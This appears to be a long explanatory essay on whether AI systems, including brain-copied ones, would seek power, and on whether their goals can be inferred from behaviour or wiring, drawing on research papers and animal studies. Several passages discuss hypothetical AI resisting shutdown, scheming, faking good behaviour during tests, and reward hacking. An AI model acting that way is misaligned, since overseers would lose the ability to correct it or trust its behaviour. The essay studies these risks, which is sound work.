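Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent in a Markov decision process, where it moves between a finite number of states. Its action in each state determines the probabilities of its next state, and a reward function gives every state a score. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total reward, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$.

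They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions $R$ it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in forever has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

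The theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" counts the ways of shuffling a reward function's scores among the states. In the shutdown example, four different scores can go to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest score is behind the open choice. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, then at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second. This is true for every reward function and every discount rate, provided that the two actions are the only ways into the states they lead to.

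Few environments are symmetrical enough for that result, so another proof covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For most shuffles, such an agent will not settle permanently in a given state if enough others are available. Shutdown is often such a state. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, the player can die at once by turning towards a ghost or reach thousands of other situations by staying alive. Staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

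The proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Trained systems are seldom optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies would disempower anyone else. In one of their examples, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

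Counting shuffles also doesn't show how likely each one is. In the shutdown example, the count remains 18 out of 24 even if copying has made one of the other six arrangements nearly certain. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In an early post on the project, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner had already softened a previous statement of his results because one of the relationships he had shown was "a bit tautological".

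### From useful means to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power is useful for most goals, that is far from enough to show that catastrophe would follow. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the leading arguments show at most that power would be useful.

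Gallow makes a similar point about wealth. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, since he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. A common reply is that a superintelligent system could acquire wealth and technology with much less sacrifice. Gallow answers that a sacrifice is something the agent doesn't want to make, so anyone who claims that its sacrifices will be small is assuming something about its desires. People who began by saying they knew nothing about those desires aren't entitled to this assumption.

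Gallow then assumes, for the sake of argument, that the system's desires are a random draw, and works out what it would probably do. If it compares only two plans with different expected consequences, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more than two plans, a bias can appear. In one example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, the first is the agent's favourite only one time in ten, so it will probably wait. The reasoning is the same as in the shutdown example, and he accepts that it shows an agent with random desires is biased towards choices that allow more choices later.

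But a bias towards having more choices may not lead an agent to protect its own survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same decision again if it lives. Most possible plans involve playing at least once, so an agent with random desires that sticks to its plans would probably pull the trigger. It also isn't clear that getting rid of people would leave an agent with more choices, since other people constantly force decisions on us. Gallow finds two other biases, towards plans that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's present desires. He finds none towards gathering resources or improving one's own thinking. The bias against chance may discourage self-improvement, because an agent can't easily foresee what a cleverer version of itself would do.

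Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is controversial. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose a system wants to make paperclips and then stops wanting to. It may have done everything the goal required while it had the goal, and afterwards it no longer has that goal to fail at. This matters for a brain-copied AI, whose learned values would keep shifting with experience as a person's do. If they are right, we can't assume that a rational system would try to prevent those shifts.

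In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, it's hard to say whether controlling a bank gives an agent more power than controlling a power station without knowing what the agent wants to do. Ranking is much easier when one option includes everything the other offers and more. Shutdown is often such a case, which is why it appears in so many of these arguments.

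How strongly an agent wants power also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people abroad. This is a good reason to doubt that every desire for power ends in extermination, but it is less reassuring about a system with unknown goals, because we don't know whether that system gives any weight to people's welfare. States also hold back because their rivals can hurt them, and a sufficiently powerful machine might not have that reason.

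### Counting possible goals

Some arguments for danger are based on the number of possible goals rather than on what is useful. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern. We are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we will probably get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In the case of AI, the Xs are goals incompatible with human survival and the Ys are the few compatible with it.

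Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a version of the counting argument that Joe Carlsmith discussed in a report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to gain power. According to this argument, there seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers, because a schemer could have almost any ulterior goal, while a non-schemer's motives must be benign. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that ordinary machine learning is impossible. For any set of training examples, the great majority of functions that fit the examples fail on new cases. If training picked among them at random, neural networks would almost always be useless outside their training data. They often work well there, so training must favour some functions heavily over others.

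Critics reply that this comparison with overfitting depends on hindsight. Researchers put a great deal of work into methods that prevent overfitting, the tendency to memorise examples instead of learning the pattern behind them. Someone who worried about overfitting before those methods existed would have been right to worry, and the equivalent methods for goals may not exist yet. This is a reasonable defence of caution, but it depends on what is known about a training method and hardly at all on the number of bad goals.

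Turner came to share the criticism. In a memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, he wrote that the field of AI alignment rests partly on confused ideas. His main point was that counting arguments about deceptive AI are weak.

Thorstad shows how easily the counts can change. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most shuffles favour entering it. This would suggest that we could make dangerous agents safe by adding enough harmless states. It seems more likely that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

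This is a serious objection to counting states, but a simpler argument for convergence doesn't rely on counting them. An agent with a factory and a bank account can do whatever it could have done with the bank account alone, and sometimes more, so it has a reason to want the factory too if the factory is easy to get. Whether it would take the factory from someone else depends on what else it cares about.

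### Whether a copied brain is a random draw

Thorstad's best example against treating values as random draws is about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more that favour crime. But his genes and upbringing made the swapped values unlikely, so it isn't mere luck that he doesn't rob old ladies. Adding more crimes to the list doesn't make those values any likelier.

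An accurate emulation of Thorstad's whole brain would share the same history, so treating its goals as a random draw would ignore nearly everything we know about it. This also applies, to a lesser degree, to any copy that reproduces a good part of the human drives. On Yudkowsky's map of possible minds, such a copy would start inside or near the tiny circle that contains humanity, so the size of the rest of the map would matter much less.

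Being near that circle is not the same as being safe, though. People have drives of their own that make them avoid death and seek status. In the shutdown example, suppose copying gives a 0.9 chance of a drive that ranks shutdown last, with random values otherwise. The probability that the best outcome is behind the open choice then rises to

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 0.975.$$

A system with a drive to survive would resist shutdown for much the same reason that a person resists a murderer, and we could predict this without appealing to instrumental convergence. So knowing that a system's goals come from a brain can raise or lower our estimate of the danger, depending on which drives its makers copied.

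A copied cortex with a new reward function is a different case, because it may have none of the drives that keep Thorstad honest. But a company would choose a reward function that its programmers could write and that seemed likely to lead to a useful product, so the cortex's goals wouldn't be a random draw from all possible goals. The relevant question is what a capable learner would do with such reward functions, and answering it doesn't require knowing how many other goals are possible.

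### Known reward functions that are still dangerous

Byrnes argued in 2026 that building artificial general intelligence with reinforcement learning, or with planning that searches for the best course of action, is terrifying given present knowledge. He includes attempts to copy the brain's methods, since he thinks the brain chooses actions this way, and he names his own employer, Astera, among the organisations making such attempts. He mostly excludes today's large language models because, he says, they get most of their behaviour from imitating human writing.

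He starts from the fact that programmers must write the reward function as computer code. A learner that works well will find ways to score highly, including ways its programmers never considered. Small systems already do this. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for seeing fewer tomatoes in need of water. It learned to put a bucket over its head. In another experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead.

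These failures are comic because the systems were weak and their surroundings were simple. Byrnes asks what would happen if a system could make inventive plans in the real world. Suppose it is rewarded when a supervisor presses a button marked "approve". The obvious way to get the button pressed is to be helpful, but kidnapping the supervisor's children would also work. He thinks every reward function proposed so far either has a similar flaw or is too vague to code. Using a trained model as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because a strong enough learner would look for strange inputs that the model wrongly scores as excellent.

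Byrnes thinks testing would not be enough either. Programmers now correct bad behaviour when they see it, but a system that understood its situation could foresee the correction and behave well until it no longer needed to. Here he relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that avoiding correction and gaining resources would help with almost any long-term goal. He claims that the reward functions people know how to write would produce agents that don't care whether humans live or die, so he doesn't need to assume that their goals are chosen at random. If true, this would supply what Thorstad said was missing from the case for catastrophe, because the agents would lack the scruples that stop him from robbing a bank.

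None of this depends on the makers not knowing the system's goals. In the earlier calculation about taking and sharing, a programmer who sets the weight on the other person's welfare to zero can read that zero in the source code and predict, before switching the system on, that it will take everything. If the makers of a brain-copied AI received a complete and truthful list of everything it wanted, the complaint in the original wiki entry would no longer apply, because the goals would be known. Byrnes's complaint would still apply if the list showed that the system cared only about the approve button. He is worried about not knowing which reward function would be safe to write.

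Thorstad thinks there is less reason to worry, because reward functions go badly wrong when programmers have to reduce their wishes to simple instructions, and a superintelligent system might understand those wishes without such instructions. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. That would not surprise Byrnes, who exempts such models from most of his argument. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what a reinforcement learner would do with real power. Byrnes adds that a learner could understand what its programmers meant and still not care. In the same way, if aliens told us that they had created us and had meant us to eat our children, we would understand them and still refuse.

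Another objection is that learners don't literally maximise their reward functions, as with the dog that came to love the rustle of the biscuit bag. Byrnes accepts this but thinks it helps very little. An agent can make mistakes, want several things at once, or want something slightly different from its reward, and still be ruthless if it doesn't care about people. For example, a system that wanted both paperclips and staples would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips.

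The human brain is the obvious counterexample, since by his account it learns from reward and plans ahead, yet most people are not ruthless most of the time. He attributes this to an unusual reward function that evolution found by trying variations over an enormous number of lifetimes. AI companies couldn't run a search on that scale, because each trial might require a full training run. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists and has spent years looking for one, partly by studying how the brain produces compassion. His argument is therefore strongest against an AI that copies the cortex but has invented rewards. It is weaker against a copy that includes the social drives, though those may not be enough to give it human values.

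The argument also depends on a forecast about systems nobody has built. The agents with the buckets and blocks show that a known reward function can lead to behaviour its designers didn't want, but not that a more capable learner would be indifferent to human life. Thorstad thinks broader training reduces such errors, as it does in people. Byrnes expects greater ability to make them more dangerous, because a better planner can exploit flaws that a weaker one would never find. Both could be partly right if broad experience removes silly errors but not those that increase the agent's reward.

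Finding out a system's goals would still be worthwhile if Byrnes is right. It could warn the makers that the system had learned bad values while they could still switch it off, though it wouldn't fix a bad reward function. One of Thorstad's examples is an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The researchers knew exactly what they had rewarded, but they discovered the agent's goal by watching its behavior.

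## Whether goals can be inferred from behaviour

The researchers who watched their agent hoard keys were asking what goal would explain its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning turns this question into a calculation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour that scores well on it. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem and tried to extract the reward function from the behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Their paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggested that machines could use the method to learn skills from experts, and that it could help establish what reward function a natural system is optimising. The makers of a brain-copied AI would want to know roughly the same thing about their machine.

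### What goes in and what comes out

To infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, an observer has to supply a good deal of information. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) describes the standard version of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the inputs are a list of states, a list of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the discount rate $\gamma$, and a record of what the agent did. The output is a reward function. For a simulated fly in a branching tunnel, the states could be places in the tunnel and the actions going left, going right and turning back. The output would then be a number for each place, representing how rewarding the fly finds it.

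Ng and Russell assumed that the agent always takes the best available action. A reward function then fits the record if, in every state $s$, the action $a^*$ that the agent takes leads to prospects at least as good as those of any other action $a$:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s').$$

Here $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the total reward the agent can expect from $s'$ onward. Oh derives this condition in a robotics lecture, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

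A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Usually many other reward functions also fit the observed behaviour. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, researchers deal with this by adding another objective. They might choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but it may not be the agent's actual reward function.

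### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, makes no more difference to what is best than switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit makes to the weather. But Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that rewards can also differ in a less obvious way without changing the best policy:

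$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

$R$ is the original reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and $R'$ is the new one. The potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent receives a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and loses it on leaving. Over the agent's whole future, the bonuses and deductions cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount.

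Suppose our fly is two steps from sugar worth 10, its journey ends there, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The first step earns nothing and the second earns 10, so the total is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Now give the halfway point a potential of 5 and everywhere else a potential of 0. The first step earns $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and the second earns $10 - 5 = 5$, so the total is again $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$. A fly with this second set of rewards also seems to enjoy getting halfway, but if both flies plan perfectly, it will always do the same thing as the fly that cares only about sugar.

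Flies that plan badly may behave differently under the two sets of rewards. A fly that considers only its next reward has no reason to take the first step under the original rewards, but under the new ones that step is worth 4.5. So to infer a fly's rewards from its behaviour, an observer must also know how far ahead it looks.

Learning adds a similar complication. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that doesn't but starts with different estimates of what its actions are worth. For a broad class of learners, the two behave indistinguishably. A newborn animal's attraction to something might therefore come from an innate drive or from an innate expectation, which is close to what Byrnes and the evolutionary psychologists disagree about.

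Other ambiguities disappear when the agent is somewhere new, as they did for the key-hoarding agent once keys were plentiful. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) offers a general framework that explains why combining behaviour from several tasks helps resolve them. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh found that watching an optimal agent under every possible set of rules for how actions lead to outcomes would remove this kind of ambiguity, but no animal always acts optimally.

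### Wanting and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how serious the problem becomes without that assumption. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The planner $p$, which turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$, contains all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$. Without some assumption about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would always produce that behaviour from that reward function.

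If the fly always goes left at a fork with sugar on the left and nothing on the right, at least three explanations fit its behaviour.

| Account of the fly | Value of sugar | How it chooses | What it does now | What it would do with a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent sugar-seeker | +1 | Takes the best option | Goes to the sugar | Goes to the sugar |
| Incompetent sugar-avoider | −1 | Takes the worst option | Goes to the sugar | Avoids the sugar |
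| Reflex without a goal | 0 | Walks towards sugar regardless of value | Goes to the sugar | Has no preference |

As long as nobody alters the fly, all three accounts make the same predictions, so it hardly matters which is right. The last column shows when it would matter. The makers of a brain-copied AI would probably want to improve its planning, and they could not tell from its present behaviour what the improved version would do.

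Choosing the simplest account is not enough to identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner turns the competent seeker into the incompetent avoider, so the two programs are almost equally long. The reflex account is even simpler. Any correct account can be run to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour, and the reflex account contains little beyond that description.

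These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true account is very short, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as changing a sign are easy to write. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a human would be much longer than the reflex account, because it would have to record the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people want would need to separate such effects from their real liking for chocolate. The arguments for this conjecture are informal, but the point about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

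The reflex account may well be true of a simulated fly with fixed connections, but it is absurd when applied to a person. Yet it is the better account by the simplicity test in both cases, so we must have some other reason for treating people differently.

One could object that a fly that tries to avoid sugar but plans so badly that it always approaches it isn't a real alternative to a fly that wants sugar, since the reversed goal and reversed planning always cancel and may correspond to nothing inside the fly. That seems right for a creature with no separate parts for valuing and planning. But the makers of a copied cortex with a slot for a reward function could read the value of sugar in the source code. They would still have to infer the values the system learned, and for those the objection is harder to assess without looking inside the system.

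### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Since behaviour alone can't justify them, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and propose building a minimal set of them into the method for inferring goals.

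Most researchers already assume that agents are noisily rational, which means that they make mistakes but choose better options more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, counting later rewards. If the fly chooses the sugar 88 times out of 100, the difference in value between the two branches is $\ln(88/12)$, or about 2. The fly's occasional mistakes are useful because, if it always chose the same branch, we could infer only which branch it prefers, not how strongly. The assumption also rules out the incompetent avoider, which would have to choose the worse option most of the time.

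With this assumption, the inference can succeed. *Efficient Inference For Inverse Reinforcement Learning And Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* reports that the logarithm of the choice probabilities is enough to determine how much better one policy is than another. A simple normalisation, which selects one of the equivalent reward functions by convention, then identifies the reward. Because this result assumes a planner, it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which is about not knowing the planner.

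People's mistakes are often systematic rather than random. If a woman intends every month to save for retirement but never does, a method that allows only for random errors would infer that she doesn't care about her old age. Owain Evans and colleagues dealt with particular biases of this kind, including short-sighted planning, by inferring them together with the person's preferences. This approach requires researchers to know which biases to look for.

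Someone trying to infer the goals of an accurate whole brain emulation could start with what psychologists know about people. A copied cortex with a new reward function might share some human biases, because it would learn in a similar way, but assumptions about what people usually want could be badly wrong for it.

### Worms on a temperature gradient

Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning on animals, so we can see how much the assumptions matter in practice. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how the worm *C. elegans* responds to temperature. They raised worms at 20°C, some with food and some without, then placed groups of 80 to 150 on plates with a temperature gradient of 14–20°C, 17–23°C or 20–26°C. Software tracked individual worms for an hour. Well-fed worms gathered near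 20°C, while starved worms avoided that temperature.

The team described a worm's state with two numbers, the temperature and how fast it was changing. They assumed that a worm tends to carry on in the direction it is already going and pays a cost for steering away from it. The best policy then has the form

$$\pi(s' \mid s) \propto P(s' \mid s)\,e^{v(s')},$$

where $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of drifting from $s$ to $s'$ without steering and $v(s')$ is the reward the worm can expect from $s'$ onwards, minus the cost of steering. A program looked for the values $v$ that made the recorded movements most probable.

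According to the fitted values, fed worms preferred to be warming up when they were below 20°C and cooling down when they were above it. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. Starved worms also followed these lines, but they avoided 20°C, using only the temperature itself and not how fast it was changing. When the team genetically destroyed a pair of sensory neurons called AFD, which detect changes in temperature, worms that would otherwise have gone to 20°C headed for the cold instead and no longer responded to the rate of change. The method correctly detected that these worms had lost a sense, which is encouraging.

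Yamaguchi and colleagues included the rate of temperature change in their model because earlier work had shown that AFD neurons respond to it. They also assumed that worms behave optimally and that similar states have similar values, and their model captured the worms' gentle steering but not their sharp turns. To check that the patterns were not due to chance, they shuffled the temperature records to make 1,000 artificial data sets and found that the real patterns were much stronger. This rules out aimless wandering, but the behaviour could still be a reflex. They compare the fed worms' strategy to "proportional-derivative control", a standard engineering method for keeping a machine at a set point, which a machine can do without wanting anything.

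### Mice in a maze

A worm's preferences may stay fairly stable for an hour, but a mouse's often don't, so Ashwood and colleagues allowed the reward function to change over time. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which two groups of 10 mice spent seven hours exploring a dark maze with 127 junctions and dead ends. One group was short of water and could drink at a port in the maze, while the other had enough water and no port.

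The model treats each mouse's reward function as a weighted combination of a few "goal maps", which give every place in the maze a value. The weights can change as the mouse moves. Ashwood and colleagues assumed that mice are noisily rational, that rewards depend only on where the mouse is, and that the weights change slowly. They selected about 200 similar journeys from each group, fitted the model to 80% of them and tested its predictions on the rest.

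For the thirsty mice, the program found one map with a high value at the water port and another with a high value at the entrance, where the mice lived. Water was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The other group also had a home map, along with one the researchers named "explore", which had value at many places in the maze and very little at home. In both groups, the model predicted the remaining journeys much better than two methods with fixed reward functions did.

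A thirsty mouse almost certainly wants water, so recovering this goal is a useful check on the method. The "explore" map is more open to interpretation. The mice might value novelty, the chance of finding food, or being away from home, and any of these could produce a similar map.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analysed the same mice on the assumption that they switch abruptly between separate intentions. It also found that thirsty mice head for the water and later return to the entrance, but it calls the second intention "tired". Its abstract reports that sudden switches describe the changes better than gradual ones. The two models broadly agree about where the mice want to go, so that conclusion seems fairly secure. They disagree about how those goals change, a question Ashwood and colleagues had settled partly by assumption.

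Newer work makes fewer assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) models a mouse's choices as depending on its past as well as its location. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) extends the analysis from mazes to freely moving mice, but it checks the inferred rewards only in settings with a limited number of separate states, because a necessary quantity is too hard to calculate in other settings.

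Most of these studies judge a reward function by how well it predicts behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the reward function with dopamine recorded in part of the striatum while mice explored an arena with no obvious rewards. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine signal, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. This suggests that behaviour contains some information about the mouse's internal signals but leaves most of the variation in them unexplained. Dopamine is also an imperfect check, since many neuroscientists think it tracks the difference between expected and actual reward.

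### Mistaken beliefs

A mouse that ignores a water port may not be thirsty, or it may believe the port is dry. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) try to separate wants from beliefs by inferring both at once. They assume the agent acts sensibly given its beliefs, even if those are wrong. In *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), Pitkow described the last step as asking which candidate explanation "best matches what the animal did".

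Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated foraging task with two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears again at random, and a coloured light gives an unreliable clue to whether food is inside. Finding food earns 1 and resting in the middle earns 0.2, while opening a box subtracts 0.3 and each step of travel subtracts 0.2. In the first box, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 at each moment, but the simulated forager believed the figure was 0.2. It was also wrong about the second box, how quickly food vanished, and the lights. Wu and colleagues say the method recovered both its mistaken beliefs and its reward function. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version that adds an analysis of simulated neural activity.

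Because the researchers designed the forager, they could compare the method's answers with the truth. But they also designed it to plan exactly as the method assumes, and it knew the general structure of the task. The test therefore shows that the calculation works when its assumptions are true. According to *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022), the method was first applied to experimental data from monkeys that used a joystick to steer towards a briefly visible target. As with any real animal, nobody could check the monkeys' inferred beliefs against their true ones.

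### What a simulation adds

Several of these difficulties are smaller for a simulated brain. Ashwood and colleagues needed more than a hundred journeys to infer a changing reward function, so they combined journeys from different mice. They left out roughly the first 25 from each mouse because they were not studying learning. Experimenters could start a simulated mouse on every journey with the same memories and level of thirst, then change one thing at a time and see what difference it made.

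Suppose nobody knows the weight $w$ that the system in the earlier calculation gives to another person's payoff. The payoffs are the same as before, except that sharing is now worth $x$ to the system instead of 6. The system shares if

$$x + 5w > 10 - 8w, \quad\text{so}\quad x > 10 - 13w.$$

Experimenters could reset the brain copy before each trial, offer a different $x$ each time and look for the point where it starts to share. If that point is 6.1, then $w$ is 0.3. Starting with a range of 0 to 10 for $x$ and halving it with each trial, they could locate the switch to within 0.01 in ten trials. Nobody could do this as cleanly with a person, who would remember the earlier offers and wonder about the experimenter's purpose.

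The measurement still depends on assuming that the system cares about payoffs and chooses competently. If it had learned to value the other person's smiles instead, it could give the same answers in every trial where a better payoff brought a bigger smile. A simulation makes it easy to run a test that distinguishes the two goals, such as offering a way to produce smiles that leaves the person worse off, but the experimenters would still need to think of that test.

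Reruns would not overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result either, because it holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. In practice, nobody will know that much about a complicated system. A situation with only 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion versions, and a system that keeps learning may later respond differently to the same version.

Experimenters also cannot safely create some of the most important situations. They could tell a system that it controls a bank, but giving an untested system control of a real one would be reckless. If the system can recognise the pretence, its behaviour may show only how it acts when people are watching. This raises Byrnes's worry that a system could behave well until it no longer needed to.

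Good behaviour in tests is more reassuring the more often a system that was only pretending to have good goals would slip up. Suppose experimenters think there is a 10% chance that a system is pretending. If a pretender recognises every test, it will pass them all, as an honest system would, and the probability stays at 10% however many tests they run. If it gives itself away in 1% of tests, independently each time, 500 clean results reduce the probability to less than 0.1%.

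Resetting the system before each test helps, because it can't learn from earlier tests and has to recognise each one afresh. But the same program, run from the same state with the same inputs (including any random numbers), behaves the same way, so the 500 tests would have to differ from one another. They would also have to resemble real situations closely enough to fool a system that might be better than the tests' designers at telling the two apart.

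## Whether goals can be read from wiring and activity

Experimenters who run a copied brain as a program can observe its behaviour, but they can also read the strength of every connection and record every simulated neuron. This could settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that a fly that wants sugar and a fly with only a reflex may behave identically, but the fly that wants sugar ought to contain some record of how good sugar is. The experimenters would still have to recognise that record among all the other numbers in the program.

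### Neuroscience on a microchip

Nobody knows the right answers for a real brain, so it is hard to check whether the usual methods of neuroscience are good enough for this. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had already stripped the coating off a chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Their wiring diagram was good enough to run a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the start-up of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

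*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip running three video games, much as neurologists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary only for *Donkey Kong*, but they do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, so there is no reason to expect that a fourth game would run without them.

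Recording the chip's activity was misleading in other ways. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. Another method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, where results build up. In *Pitfall*, it did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

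The most successful method searched for a few patterns that together account for the activity of all the transistors. Jonas and Kording compared the patterns found while the chip ran *Space Invaders* with 25 signals that engineers know it uses. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third matched the signal for whether it is reading from memory or writing to it. These were real discoveries, but none of the methods showed what an engineering student learns about how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result.

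The same wiring ran all three games, so the rules of *Donkey Kong* were in a program that the chip read from memory, not in the wiring. Brains don't separate the processor from the memory so neatly, and a sufficiently detailed scan would record some of what a brain has learned. Even so, someone who understood only the general design of a cortex would be in much the same position as someone who understood the chip but had never seen the game.

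Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. The parts of a brain may be more specialised than those of a processor, and removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also applied the methods without using what they knew about computers. They write that if researchers could guess the right structure, testing the guess would be reasonably easy. So the experiment is strong evidence against expecting goals to emerge from a mass of data, but much weaker evidence against using a theory of where a particular goal should be to look for it.

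### Why the wiring is not enough

The chip was easier than a scanned brain in another respect, because engineers know exactly what a transistor does with its inputs. A connectome doesn't show what each neuron does with its inputs. The worm *C. elegans* has the most mature connectome of any animal, and *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared it with how signals actually travel through the worm's head.

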